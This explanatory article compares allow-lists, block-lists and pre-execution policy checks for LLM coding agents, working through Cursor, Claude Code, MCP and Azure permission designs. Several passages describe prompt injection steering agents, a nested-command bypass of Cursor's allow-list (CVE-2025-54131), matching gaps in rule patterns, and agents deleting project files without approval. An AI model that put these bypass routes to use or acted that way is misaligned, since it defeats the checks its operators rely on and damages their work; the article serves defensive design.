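# Deny-by-default tool allow-lists and pre-execution policy checks for LLM agents

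## Tools, permissions and the two kinds of list

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop where it can request actions and see their results. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, offers it tools (such as a web search, a database query or a shell that runs typed commands), carries out its requests and returns the results. Because requests take effect only through the harness, it can also block them.

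A list is the simplest way to tell a harness what to refuse. An allow-list names the actions an agent may take, while a block-list, called a denylist in some products, names those it may not. Allow-lists go with a deny-by-default rule, under which the harness refuses any action that no permission matches, or holds it until a person approves. In a policy check, the harness decides whether to allow an action, deny it or ask for approval. This happens before the action runs because a later check could detect damage such as a deleted database but not undo it.

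*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents and counts safety and permissions among the seven parts of every harness, but this part varies widely. In Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent of roughly 100 lines, it consists of a cap on cost and a cap on steps. OpenAI's Codex combines policy rules, a language model that reviews approvals, and operating-system limits on three platforms. The number of tools that need a permission decision is also growing fast. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that act on the world.

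### One tool call, from request to effect

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for messages between an agent's software and a server that offers tools. The project's post on the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives a typical message, with the method `tools/call`, the tool name `search`, and arguments that hold one query, "otters".

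Before that message leaves the machine, the harness puts a description of each available tool into the model's input. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that gives a tool's name and its arguments. This request has no effect outside the model until the harness acts on it. The harness parses the request, looks up the name among the tools it knows, and decides whether to go ahead. If it does, it sends the message to the server, which runs the search. The harness then formats the result and adds it to the model's input for the next round.

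Checks can be placed at several points on this path. The earliest is the tool description, since the model has little reason to request a tool that the harness leaves out. The main check comes after the model makes a request and before the message is sent. The server can also check the credentials that arrive with a call, but this is a weaker check because an agent often carries credentials that allow far more than the task requires. Surapani and colleagues frame the question as whether the specific action is authorized, which a valid credential does not settle.

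The last of these is the sandbox, a set of restrictions on files, network and processes that the operating system or a separate machine enforces regardless of the command. It limits the damage if a policy check, which runs before the request is carried out, wrongly allows it.

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a harness that keeps the model's proposal and the harness's authorisation strictly apart. They write the decision as a function:

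*D*(tool, arguments, state, policy) → allow, ask or deny

The arguments matter as well as the tool, since reading a project file differs from reading a password file. State covers whatever else is true at that moment, such as whether the user has put the agent in read-only mode. It can also include what the agent has already read, and a March 2026 post by Model Context Protocol (2026) explains why that is worth tracking. The safety of an email search tool depends on what else the agent does in the session. If the agent also reads untrusted web pages and can send messages out, an attacker has everything needed to steal the mail.

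That attack works through prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page or a calendar entry. The model follows them because it cannot reliably distinguish them from the user's instructions. This is the main reason to put the check in the harness, since even a firm written instruction is only more text in the model's input, which the attacker's text may override. Jin and colleagues treat the model as an unreliable component that may misinterpret a policy or be manipulated, and they do not rely on natural-language instructions for security.

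Their example is a support desk with four tools. The agent may look up a customer, search the help articles and draft a reply. Sending the reply is a separate tool, and the policy allows it only if the call includes a confidence of at least 0.9. Separating sending from drafting is sensible, but the threshold is less so, because the model supplies the confidence value as one of the call's arguments and the rule is only as reliable as that value.

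The outcome depends on the order of the rules as well as their content. Agentao's harness first denies anything on a short list of hard prohibitions, then anything that would change data in read-only mode, then anything denied for that run. It then checks the host application's rules and the current mode's rules, and the first match decides. If nothing matches, the harness asks before running a tool marked "requires confirmation" and allows any other call.

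Agentao only partly denies by default. The harness rejects unknown tool names, but it runs any installed tool that no rule mentions and nobody has marked for confirmation. Jin and colleagues call the procedure conservative, which is fair for malformed calls and unknown names but overstates its caution elsewhere. They ran no quantitative evaluation, so it is unknown how often such a policy decides correctly.

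When the check denies a tool call, the harness sends the model a message reporting the refusal and telling it not to try the same thing another way. The model may ignore that instruction, but any new attempt goes through the same check.

### What each list gets wrong

Let *U* be the set of all calls an agent could make. The person in charge would accept some of them, *W* (wanted), and object to the rest, *H* (harmful). Nobody has written down *W* or *H*, so each kind of list only approximates them.

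An allow-list *A* permits *A* and nothing else. A block-list *B* permits *U* − *B*, meaning everything in *U* that is outside *B*. Both can fail in both directions:

| | Harmful calls that run | Wanted calls that the harness refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Allow-list *A* | calls in both *A* and *H* (someone listed a harmful call) | *W* − *A* (nobody listed a wanted call) |
| Block-list *B* | *H* − *B* (nobody listed a harmful call) | calls in both *B* and *W* (someone listed a wanted call) |

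Forgetting an entry on an allow-list stops the agent from doing something useful, whereas forgetting one on a block-list lets it do something harmful. With perfect knowledge the choice would not matter, because one could set the block-list to *B* = *U* − *A*, where *U* is the set of all possible calls and *A* is the allow-list, and both lists would permit exactly the same calls.

They would do so only until *U* changed. If a set *N* of new calls became possible, the allow-list would still permit only *A*, so it would block all of *N*, including the useful calls. The block-list would permit all of *N*, including the harmful calls, as well as everything it permitted before.

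A hypothetical server for customer records has five tools: search, read, add a note, update, and export everything. Two operators each want their agent to use only the first four. One writes an allow-list naming those four, and the other writes a block-list naming the export tool. Both agents can use the same four tools until the vendor adds a sixth, which deletes records. The agent with the block-list can then use the new tool too, because its list doesn't name it.

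| | Five tools | Six tools | Can the agent delete records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow-list of four names | 4 permitted, 1 refused | 4 permitted, 2 refused | No |
| Block-list of one name | 4 permitted, 1 refused | 5 permitted, 1 refused | Yes |

Neither operator changed a setting. If the sixth tool had merged duplicate records, which both operators wanted, the allow-list would instead have produced the wrong result by blocking it.

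Suppose an update brings ten new tools, nine useful and one harmful. The allow-list wrongly blocks nine and the block-list wrongly allows one. The block-list makes fewer mistakes, so the case for deny by default depends on how much harm each mistake does. If leaving a harmful tool open does *L* harm on average, and keeping a useful one shut until somebody adds it does *c*, the allow-list is better when *L* is more than nine times *c*. *L* easily exceeds that threshold for a tool that deletes customer records, but probably doesn't for one that changes the colour of a chart.

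Real products offer both patterns. Anthropic's *MCP connector* documentation page describes a setting called `enabled`, which is true for every tool by default. Developers can write an allow-list by changing the default to false and switching on named tools, or a block-list by keeping the default and switching named tools off. For read-only assistants, the page recommends a block-list of tools that write or destroy data. This is an odd recommendation, because the page also warns that a server can change its tools at any time, and a block-list would leave a new deletion tool enabled in an assistant that is meant only to read.

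According to that page, if a developer configures a tool name that the server does not have, the system logs a warning on Anthropic's side but returns no error. A misspelled name in an allow-list therefore leaves the intended tool off, which someone will notice the first time the agent needs it. In a block-list, the same mistake leaves the tool on, and everything appears to work.

In September 2026 Anthropic added a test feature that lets developers pin a server's tool list, so that the model keeps receiving the same tools even if the server changes them. In the terms above, pinning keeps *N* empty, so a block-list stays about as effective as it was when its author wrote it. Pinning freezes the tools' names, descriptions and argument formats, but the server can still change the code behind them.

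That last gap also affects allow-lists. Allowing a tool by name means trusting whoever supplies it. MCP lets a server attach hints to a tool, such as that it is read-only, but a dishonest server can attach that hint to a tool that deletes files. The standard requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they trust the server.

Tool names can also be far too coarse. Mini-SWE-Agent's only tool is a shell, so an allow-list with just that one entry still permits every command the shell can run. For such an agent, *U* has to contain individual commands, and the harness has to recognise harmful ones, which is much harder than comparing tool names.

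### The older principles

Computer scientists settled most of this argument in principle half a century ago. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for controlling which programs and users may reach which information. They offered the principles because no one knew how to build a large system without flaws, and described them as warnings, not absolute rules.

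"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" lists fail-safe defaults among its design principles, and this is the one most relevant to lists. The paper credits it to E. Glaser in 1965: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." It gives two reasons. In a large system, some objects will get too little thought, and denying access to those by default is safer. Mistakes are also easier to detect in a mechanism that grants permission, because it tends to fail by refusing access, which users notice quickly. A mechanism that excludes tends to fail by allowing access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. For example, a misspelled tool name in an allow-list blocks the intended tool, while the same mistake in a deny-list leaves the tool available.

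The MCP standard follows this principle in its rules for tool hints. If a tool has no hints, the default is to assume that it changes things and that the changes may be destructive. But many servers ship tools without hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply this default, so a user's protection depends partly on which client they run.

Complete mediation is the principle that a system must check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder advise scepticism about proposals to save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because that result becomes outdated when authority changes. The same caution applies when a harness remembers a user's approval of a command for the rest of a session, because the agent may have read a hostile web page by the time it runs the command again.

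Least privilege means that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. Its purpose is mostly to limit damage after an accident or error. The principle applies whether the program is good or bad, which suits agents well because a model may behave well nearly all the time and still be misled. Least privilege limits what it can reach when that happens.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer, proposed the reference monitor. This mechanism checks every reference by any program to any program, data or device against a list of authorised types of reference. It must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The report found that a commercial operating system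 of the day did not meet these requirements. The system suspended its memory checks whenever its supervisor program ran, so the checks were not always in force. The supervisor could not serve as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely.

A harness that checks tool calls is a candidate reference monitor, and Anderson's requirements are a good way to find its weak points. An agent that can edit the file holding its own permissions fails the first requirement. Saltzer and Schroeder made the same point with the example of a user named O'Hara. To establish whether O'Hara could reach a certain file, one must ask whether O'Hara has access, can change who has access, or can change who may make that change. The second requirement fails if tools from a plug-in or a helper agent bypass the check, which is why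 Agentao sends all of them through the same decision function. The third requirement concerns size, and Barbaste and colleagues found production harnesses that run to a million lines. The part that decides whether to allow a call can be far smaller, provided the developers have kept it separate.

Anderson also judged that a secure query system was feasible on existing machines, given trustworthy builders, as long as users could only run queries through the checked interface. Once users could write general programs, existing systems could not protect against a malicious user. The same distinction fits agents well. An agent with five fixed tools is close to the query system, while an agent with a shell is like a user who can write general programs.

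### Why a good list is hard to write

The main drawback of an allow-list is that the harness refuses the legitimate work in *W* − *A*. The outcome "ask" is meant to reduce this problem by passing doubtful cases to a person, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification recommends, without requiring it, that a human should always be able to deny a tool call. But each question takes a person's time, and someone must be there to answer it. Jin and colleagues describe an agent that a scheduler starts at a fixed time to write a digest, possibly with nobody at the keyboard. For that agent, the operator must settle every doubtful case beforehand, and a denied action may end the run.

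Saltzer and Schroeder made ease of use, which they called psychological acceptability, one of their eight principles because people get rid of protections they find tiresome. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) likewise warns that users of agents will reject or switch off an overly burdensome mechanism. There are already signs of this. The March 2026 post on MCP's hints reports that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, and that about 17% of users enable GitHub's read-only mode, a very simple restriction.

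Telling the operator to write a better list is reasonable advice for a conventional program, but less so for a general-purpose agent. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can declare at installation the permissions it needs, and an outsider can inspect the code to check whether it needs them. A general-purpose agent has no fixed program to inspect, and each user request may call for something quite different from the last.

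In their example, a browser agent is told to post a comment saying that the job is done on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The least-privilege policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and blocks everything else in GitLab and the user's browser session. This policy is easy to state after reading the instruction, but nobody could have written it beforehand.

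Anthropic's documentation for its managed agents gives an example of an allow-list that an operator can write in advance. It permits three GitHub tools: read an issue, list issues and add a comment. The list blocks every other tool on the server, but because it only names tools, the agent can comment on any issue its credentials reach, even when the user asked about only one.

The user then asks the agent to summarise issue 745 as well. The harness could clear the agent's memory and write a new policy from this request alone. Christodorescu and colleagues consider that secure but wasteful, since the agent loses everything it has learned. The harness could instead adjust the existing policy while the agent's context holds text from the issue page, but anyone who can post there may have written that text to influence the policy. Christodorescu and colleagues leave this as an open research problem.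 Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that static, handwritten access rules soon stop suiting the task, because an agent's plans change as it learns new facts. Some researchers have therefore tried generating a policy for each task. Conseca, one of several systems listed in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), does this.

Even with a fresh policy for each task, it may be unclear what the task includes. Suppose the agent opens issue 745 and finds that it depends on another issue. A good assistant would read that one too and summarise both. A policy that names only issue 745 blocks the step that makes the summary useful. Loosening the policy to permit that step also allows whoever wrote issue 745 to send the agent somewhere else.

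## Cursor: forbidden commands replaced by permitted ones

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent that can read and edit files and run terminal commands. On 30 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the editor had been renamed Grok Build but kept the same harness. Everything below happened under the old name.

By default, Cursor's agent may read files and edit those in the project without approval, but the user must approve every terminal command. Users who tired of approving commands could turn on auto-run, which came with a block-list. According to Information Security Buzz, the agent needed explicit permission to run commands the user had listed as dangerous. Other commands ran immediately. Outside security researchers then found several ways for a compromised agent to bypass the list, and Cursor's team acknowledged the problem.

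Cursor 1.3 removed the block-list in July 2025. Cursor's *Changelog* lists the change as one of six small improvements: "Improved security by removing denylist (in favor of allowlists) for auto-run". The editor already had an allow-list, so the change only took away the option of auto-running everything except a few named commands.

Cursor probably made this change because a shell offers many ways to produce the same effect. A user writing a block-list has to think of all of them, but an allow-list needs only one command for each job. The set of harmful commands that nobody listed, *H* − *B*, stays large however long the user works on *B*.

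People easily confuse deny by default with allow by default. In *Auto-Run in Agent Mode*, a forum post about the earlier version 0.49.5, a user turned on auto-run, emptied the allow-list and expected every command to run. Cursor kept asking for confirmation, as deny by default requires.

The switch went badly for some users. In the Cursor forum thread *Executes commands without permission*, a user named positron complained that a July 2025 build of version 1.3.0 had run commands unasked and deleted a file. The update seemed to have turned auto-run on. It also moved the keyboard focus to a menu, so a user who pressed Enter, thinking they were editing code, ran the command selected in the menu. Someone replying for Cursor apologised and promised a fix. A better list would not have helped much, because the editor was in a mode the user had not chosen and treated a stray keystroke as approval.

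### A permitted command with another inside it

Version 1.3 also fixed a flaw in the allow-list, described in NVD's *CVE-2025-54131 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's software vulnerability database. The flaw affected users who had switched from approving every command to using an allow-list. A permitted command could contain a second command, which ran without approval even if it was not on the list. An attacker could exploit this by using prompt injection to make the agent request such a command.

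Nobody had put a harmful command on the list, so this is a different mistake from the ones a list's author can make. The harness never compares the command itself with the list. It compares its own reading of the command. If *r*(*c*) is the harness's reading of command *c*, an allow-list *A* really permits

{ *c* : *r*(*c*) is in *A* }

This set equals *A* only if the harness identifies everything the shell will do with the command. The flawed versions missed the inner command, so they permitted far more than the list the user saw. Removing entries from the list would not have fixed this. A harness that cannot fully parse a command should treat it as unlisted.

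Cursor's current allow-list still uses fairly simple matching. According to Cursor's *permissions.json reference*, each entry is a command or the beginning of one. The entry `git status` covers that command with any further arguments, while `git` covers everything the version-control program Git can do, including publishing or discarding work. Entries match only whole words, so `git` does not permit the separate program `gitk`.

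The text of some commands reveals little about what they will do. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, a post on Cursor's blog, Gomes and McPeak give the example of a command that runs a Python script, which may be safe or unsafe depending on what the script contains. A user who adds such a command to an allow-list is trusting a script that may change later.

The list can also grow without its owner adding anything, because Cursor combines the entries in a user's personal permissions file with those in a file stored in the project. This lets teammates share rules, but it makes the list only as trustworthy as the people who can change the project. If administrators set the list centrally, neither file can add entries.

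### The three run modes

Cursor rearranged these settings repeatedly over the following year. By May 2026, when version 3.6 appeared, it had settled on three modes, which Cursor's *Run Modes* page sets out:

| Mode | Runs without asking | Goes to the sandbox | Goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-review | Calls on the allow-list | Other shell commands that can work within the sandbox's limits | All other calls, which a classifier reviews |
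| Allowlist | Calls on the allow-list | Supported shell commands, if the user has turned sandboxing on | All other calls, which the user reviews |
| Run Everything | Every call | Nothing | Nothing |

Commands that go to the sandbox also run without a prompt. An older mode, Ask Every Time, is no longer available to new users, and Cursor tells them to choose Allowlist and leave the list empty. That presumably works only with sandboxing off, since sandboxed commands run without a prompt even when the list is empty.

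Auto-review is the recommended default. Suppose a user has put `git status` on the allow-list and asks the agent to fix a bug. When the agent requests `git status`, it runs immediately. The agent then runs the project's tests. These are not on the list, but they need only the project's own files, so they run in the sandbox. If the agent next tries to write to a folder elsewhere on the machine, which the sandbox does not permit, the request goes to the classifier, which can allow it or block it with an explanation. After a block, the agent may try another route or persist with the request, in which case the user gets a prompt. Calls to MCP tools and web fetches skip the sandbox, which handles only shell commands.

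The sandbox lets a command read and write within the project, apart from some protected configuration files. It blocks writes elsewhere, except to temporary folders and any paths the user has added. By default, a command can read files outside the project, but since October 2026 users have been able to require approval for that. Network access has its own allow-list, which by default includes many package registries and code hosts such as GitHub.

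Cursor built Auto-review to reduce approval prompts. Gomes and McPeak argue that people stop reading prompts carefully after enough repetition, which makes approval less meaningful. They report that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, but this figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions it lets through.

### Guardrails and a hard boundary

Cursor's *Agent Security* page describes the run modes as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". An earlier version of the page said that Cursor did not consider the allow-list a security control, although a changelog had presented the move to allow-lists as a security improvement. Both statements can be true, because the change made accidents and successful attacks less likely, but Cursor did not guarantee that it would prevent them.

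A hard boundary must hold even when the harness has misread the command and the model is following an attacker's instructions. The sandbox is designed to do this because the operating system enforces it. The summer 2026 version of Cursor's *Run Modes* explains that on a Mac the sandbox uses Seatbelt, a part of the operating system that restricts a command and every process it starts. On Linux, one component restricts access to files and another blocks unsafe requests to the operating system. Hiding one command inside another doesn't help an attacker avoid these limits, because they apply to both commands.

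Auto-review as a whole is less strict than its sandbox, because some commands can run outside the sandbox. Commands on the allow-list skip it. If a sandbox restriction makes a command fail, the agent can ask to rerun it outside, and the classifier reviews the request. Auto-review is therefore not a hard boundary, since a model's judgment decides whether these commands leave the sandbox. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, the announcement of the feature, warns that the classifier can allow calls it should block and block calls it should allow. It advises people who want strict control to use Allowlist and approve calls themselves.

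The modes also don't cover most edits to project files, which the agent can make without approval. Cursor warns that if the user's software reloads changed files automatically, the new code might run before anyone has reviewed it. In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, this is a failure of complete mediation, because the code runs without passing through the check on commands. Cursor's Cloud Agents come closer to a hard boundary. They never ask for approval, but each runs on its own machine, so a mistaken deletion there doesn't affect the user's laptop. The agent could still do harm through any outside service that the machine has credentials for.

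### Users who wanted the allow-list without the sandbox

Cursor 2.0, released in late 2025, removed the allow-list from the main settings. The forum thread *Tool/command allow-list gone in 2.0?* reports that it was still available under an option for the old terminal tool. By January 2026, the main choices were to ask every time, to run commands in the sandbox and use an allow-list for commands outside it, or to run everything.

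The user who opened the thread *No option to use allowlist without sandbox* objected that allowlists and sandboxes solve different problems. This user did not want the model to run code without asking, even in a sandbox. A second complaint was that the model often tried a command in the sandbox, failed, and then asked for permission to run it again. Another user needed packages from private servers and did not want to give Cursor the credentials.

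They were right about the distinction. If every command that fits in the sandbox runs automatically, the allow-list only determines which commands run without the sandbox, not which run without asking. Cursor has since met the request by making sandboxing optional in Allowlist mode.

In the later discussion of Auto-review, one user asked for that mode without the sandbox, arguing that an allow-list and a classifier should be enough. This request is harder to defend. Removing the sandbox would prevent some failures that confuse the model, but it would also remove the only layer that still works when the harness or the classifier wrongly allows a command.

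### Would an "always ask" rule be enough?

Other users wanted the block-list back. In *Is Cursor Agent denylist not on settings UI now?*, one asked for harmless commands to run automatically and for high-risk ones, such as deleting files or formatting a disk, to need explicit permission every time. Another had watched the agent delete project files without asking. Cursor had reported that the command was running in a sandbox, but the files were gone, and the editor offered no button to reject the change.

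The complaint is fair, because a sandbox that lets the agent write anywhere in the project also lets it delete anything there, and the project may be what the user cares about most. Version control, which Cursor recommends, can restore committed files but not changes made since the last commit.

What these users describe is an "always ask" rule, and the old block-list was already close to one, since users could still approve a listed command. The important difference is in what happens to everything else. Let *S* be the unlisted commands that can run in the sandbox, *C* the remaining calls that the classifier allows, and *Q* the actions for which the user always wants a prompt. Auto-review with such a rule would run these calls unasked:

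(*A* ∪ *S* ∪ *C*) − *Q*

The rule can only remove commands from the set. If the harness doesn't recognise that a deletion belongs to *Q*, the command goes through the same checks as it would without the rule, whereas a command that the old block-list missed simply ran.

The rule matters much more in Auto-review than in Allowlist with sandboxing off. In Auto-review, a deletion inside the project falls in *S* and can run without a prompt. In Allowlist with sandboxing off, unlisted commands already wait for approval, so the rule matters only for exceptions to broad entries, such as permitting `git` but asking before anything is published.

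The rule would work best against honest mistakes. An agent that has misunderstood its task will probably delete a file with an ordinary command, which a harness can recognise by name. Someone steering the agent through prompt injection has a reason to disguise the deletion, and against a disguised command the rule has the same weakness as the old block-list. The users in the thread were worried about mistakes, so it would be a real improvement for them.

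Cursor already offers several partial versions. One setting, File-Deletion Protection, stops the agent from deleting files automatically, and Cursor says it can require approval even when the run mode would not. This covers the most common request, but not disk formatting or commands of the user's own choosing. It is unclear whether the setting applies in Run Everything, which Cursor describes in the same documentation as running every call without checks.

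Users can also write instructions for the classifier in plain English. Cursor's example asks it to reject deletions so that the user can review them. Cursor calls such instructions "steering, not enforcement". They also do not affect commands that can run in the sandbox, because those commands do not go to the classifier.

A third route is a hook, a user-written script that the harness runs before a shell command and that can return "allow", "deny" or "ask". "Ask" has been unreliable. A forum report titled *Hooks* found that it produced a prompt in version 2.1.50 but not in 2.4.21, where the command ran without one. Another user's report, *beforeShellExecution returns permission*, described the same failure for a sandboxed command. A reply in *The cursor hooks did not execute as expected* confirmed in spring 2026 that Cursor did not enforce "ask" for shell commands, recommended "deny" as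 the only answer that worked reliably, and gave no date for a fix. In mid-2026, ragnoroct was still requesting that all three answers be binding, in *Support authoritative `allow`, `deny`, and `ask` verdicts from hooks*.

Using "deny" instead is safe but clumsy, because the user must then carry out every legitimate deletion by hand. According to Cursor's documentation, if a hook fails, the action proceeds by default. This is the wrong default for a safety rule, because a broken script removes the protection without stopping the work.

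The rule can be built, since the code editor Zed already has a setting for actions that always need confirmation. Zed's *tool permissions* page ranks this setting below denial but above permission. It still applies when the user has chosen to approve everything else automatically. Zed also splits chained commands and checks each part, which reduces the risk of missing a deletion in the middle of a longer command.

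Cursor still supports block-lists in the version that runs in a terminal. Its *Permissions* page describes deny rules alongside allow rules, with deny rules taking precedence. The sample configuration permits Git and forbids the standard command for deleting files.

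## Claude Code: rules matched against the text of a command

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs in a terminal or code editor and uses Claude models to read and edit files, fetch web pages and run shell commands. Like Cursor's terminal version, it has allow and deny rules, but it also has ask rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, an allow rule lets a matching call run without approval, an ask rule makes the harness prompt the user, and a deny rule blocks the call.

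A rule is a tool's name, optionally followed by a pattern in parentheses. The shell tool is called Bash, so the rule `Bash` covers every shell command, while `Bash(npm test)` covers only `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests. Users write rules in settings files or create them by answering a prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again". For the test command, that answer saves the allow rule `Bash(npm test *)`, where the star matches any further text. The rule then applies to later sessions in the same repository. Claude Code offers this answer only if the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow.

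### Deny, then ask, then allow

Claude Code looks through the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and the first match decides. It makes no difference how specific a rule is. In Anthropic's example, the deny rule `Bash(aws *)` covers every command for Amazon's cloud service, so it also blocks the harmless listing command that a narrower allow rule, `Bash(aws s3 ls)`, would permit. If *A*, *Q* and *B* are the calls that match allow, ask and deny rules, the calls that run because of a rule are

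*A* − (*B* ∪ *Q*)

Adding to *A* never removes anything from *B* or *Q*. This is useful because a company can set some rules centrally, a project can carry its own, and users add more when they answer prompts. If the more specific rule took precedence, one hasty "don't ask again" could create an exception to a company-wide ban. Because deny rules take precedence, someone reading a ban doesn't have to check every allow rule for exceptions.

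As a result, users cannot block all of Amazon's commands except the listing one. A user who wants roughly that effect can drop the deny rule and keep the allow rule, because Claude Code's strictest interactive mode prompts for approval of unlisted shell commands. But a prompt is weaker than a refusal, since a tired user may approve a command that a deny rule would have blocked. The user could instead write a deny rule for each harmful command, but as with any block-list, harmful commands left off the list would not be blocked.

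Rules about files are more flexible. A user can block every file whose name ends in `.env`, a common place for passwords, and then exempt `sample.env`. The exemption applies only to rules from the same source, so a project's settings can't exempt a file that the company's settings block.

### Calls that match no rule

The order of the rules doesn't settle whether Claude Code denies by default. That depends on the permission mode, which Anthropic describes on a separate page:

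| Mode | A shell command that no rule matches |
|---|---|
| Manual | waits for the user's approval |
| Auto | normally goes to a classifier |
| Don't ask | the harness refuses it |
| Bypass permissions | runs |

Claude Code normally runs a built-in set of read-only commands without a prompt. It prompts before a few very destructive deletions even in the bypass mode, unless the user turns that prompt off.

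Deny rules work in all four modes, but allow rules have no effect in bypass mode, where nearly everything runs already. The same settings file is thus mainly an allow-list in Manual mode and a block-list in bypass mode. Anthropic advises using bypass mode only in isolated environments where the agent can't cause damage.

Interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code now start in auto mode by default. Unattended scripted runs start in Manual mode, and the harness denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has supplied another way to approve it.

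### Azure's hooks can overrule a ban

Like Cursor, Claude Code runs users' hooks before a tool call. A hook that returns "allow" can skip an ordinary prompt, but the harness still applies its deny and ask rules. By contrast, according to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, a user-defined hook that returns "allow" in Azure SRE Agent, which looks after cloud systems, overrides every rule, including a system-wide deny rule.

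| | Claude Code | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the rules | deny, ask, allow | deny, allow, ask |
| A call matches both an allow and an ask rule | asks | runs |
| A hook allows a call that a deny rule matches | stays blocked | runs |
| No rule matches | the mode decides | default settings apply, and the call runs if they require no approval |

Azure's design has some advantages. A hook can check the circumstances of a call, so an administrator could ban all deletions but let a hook permit the deletion of test machines. Only administrators can create hooks, and they also write the bans, so a hook gives nobody new authority. Azure logs every override. However, a hook that returns "allow" too readily cancels every ban on the calls it allows. Azure's hooks can be language models that judge the call, and text that misled the agent might mislead them too.

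The same design would be much riskier in Claude Code, because developers can store hooks in a project's settings file and share them with the code. A downloaded project could then include a hook that exempts it from the user's bans.

Claude Code has one exception to this order. A "mod", a plug-in whose functions run inside the Claude Code program, can approve a call after the hooks have finished. If the machine has centrally managed settings or the session uses a Team or Enterprise login, a deny rule's refusal still stands by default. Otherwise, a mod can approve a call that the rule refuses, so an individual user's deny rules depend on the mods that user installs.

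### Removing a tool or blocking some of its uses

A deny rule that is only a tool's name, such as `Bash`, removes the tool from Claude's context. A deny rule with a pattern, such as `Bash(git push *)`, leaves the tool available and blocks matching calls when Claude attempts them.

Removing the shell tool is far more reliable than blocking command patterns because the harness only has to compare tool names and doesn't have to interpret a command. However, it also prevents legitimate uses of the shell, such as running the project's tests. Blocking a pattern keeps the shell useful, but the model still has a general-purpose tool and may respond to a refusal by trying another command for the same job.

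A rule can also fail because it uses the wrong tool name. The label that Claude Code shows for a tool can differ from the name that rules use. For example, a rule for the tool labeled "Stop Task" must use the name `TaskStop`. Claude Code warns the user at startup if a deny or ask rule names no known tool, which catches some misspellings. But the check skips any name that contains an underscore, as all MCP tool names do, so a misspelled deny rule for an MCP server's deletion tool produces no warning.

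Claude Code accepts broader patterns for denying tools than for allowing them. A deny rule can use a `*` wildcard to cover every MCP tool from every server. An allow rule can use the wildcard only after naming a specific server, and Claude Code skips allow rules that don't. Even so, a rule that allows all of a server's tools also allows any tools the server's operator adds later.

### How a command gets matched

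For a shell command, the harness has to turn a line of text into a decision. The line may hold several commands that the shell runs one after another, so Claude Code first splits it at the symbols that separate commands. It then compares each part with the rules. Let the parts be *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, and let *R* be the built-in set of read-only commands. Leaving aside some special cases, the outcome is:

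1. refuse if any *c*ᵢ is in *B*
2. otherwise ask if any *c*ᵢ is in *Q*
3. otherwise run if every *c*ᵢ is in *A* ∪ *R*
4. otherwise leave the decision to the permission mode

Claude Code blocks a whole command line if a deny rule matches any part of it, and permits the line only if allow rules cover every part. Deny and ask rules also apply to commands nested inside other commands, a case that Cursor's allow-list mishandled in 2025.

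Before comparing a part with the rules, Claude Code removes any wrapper that is on a short, fixed list. A wrapper is a small program that runs another command under some condition, such as a time limit. For example, the rule `Bash(npm test *)` covers `timeout 30 npm test`, which runs the tests with a 30-second limit. Many other programs also run whatever command follows them, but Claude Code doesn't check that command separately for most of them, so a broad allow rule for one of these programs permits almost anything. Anthropic tells users to name both the outer program and the inner command in such a rule. For some of these programs, Claude Code ignores broad allow rules and asks the user.

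Claude Code compares rules with commands as strings. A pattern without a star matches one exact command, and a star matches any text, including spaces. As in Cursor, a pattern as broad as `Bash(git *)` permits everything Git can do, but the star needs a space before it to limit the match to whole words. `Bash(ls *)` covers the file-listing command `ls` but not the separate program `lsof`, whereas `Bash(ls*)` covers both.

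A star near the start of a rule is riskier than it looks. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, *Configure permissions*, included `Bash(git * main)` among its sample allow rules. The star matches any Git operation and any options before it, including one that can make Git run another program. Claude Code now warns at startup about allow rules like this. Ordinary users will presumably write such rules too, since Anthropic, which wrote the matcher, published one as an example.

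The read-only set *R* is an allow-list that Anthropic maintains for all users. It includes commands that list, print or search files. Users can't remove entries, but they can add an ask or deny rule for any of them. The set spares users many permission prompts, but deciding what counts as read-only has required many exceptions. Some commands that normally only search or sort can also write or delete with certain options. Claude Code asks about these when the line contains an unquoted star, because the shell will replace the star with filenames, and one of them could be read as such an option.

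Even a harmless command can overwrite a file if its output is redirected there. Claude Code separately checks the destination against its rules for editing files, so permission to run the command doesn't include permission to write to the file.

When the harness can't work out what a line contains, it asks for approval instead of treating the line as read-only. In Manual mode, it always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters because they are too long for it to analyze.

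### One test command in several chains

Suppose a user in Manual mode has one allow rule, `Bash(npm test *)`, and one deny rule, `Bash(git push *)`, which stops the agent from publishing code. The shell runs the command after `&&` if the one before it succeeded.

| Command that Claude requests | What the harness finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | an allowed command | runs |
| `cd packages/api && timeout 30 npm test` | a move to a folder inside the project, then an allowed command in a wrapper | runs |
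| `npm test && npm install` | an allowed command, then one that no rule covers | asks |
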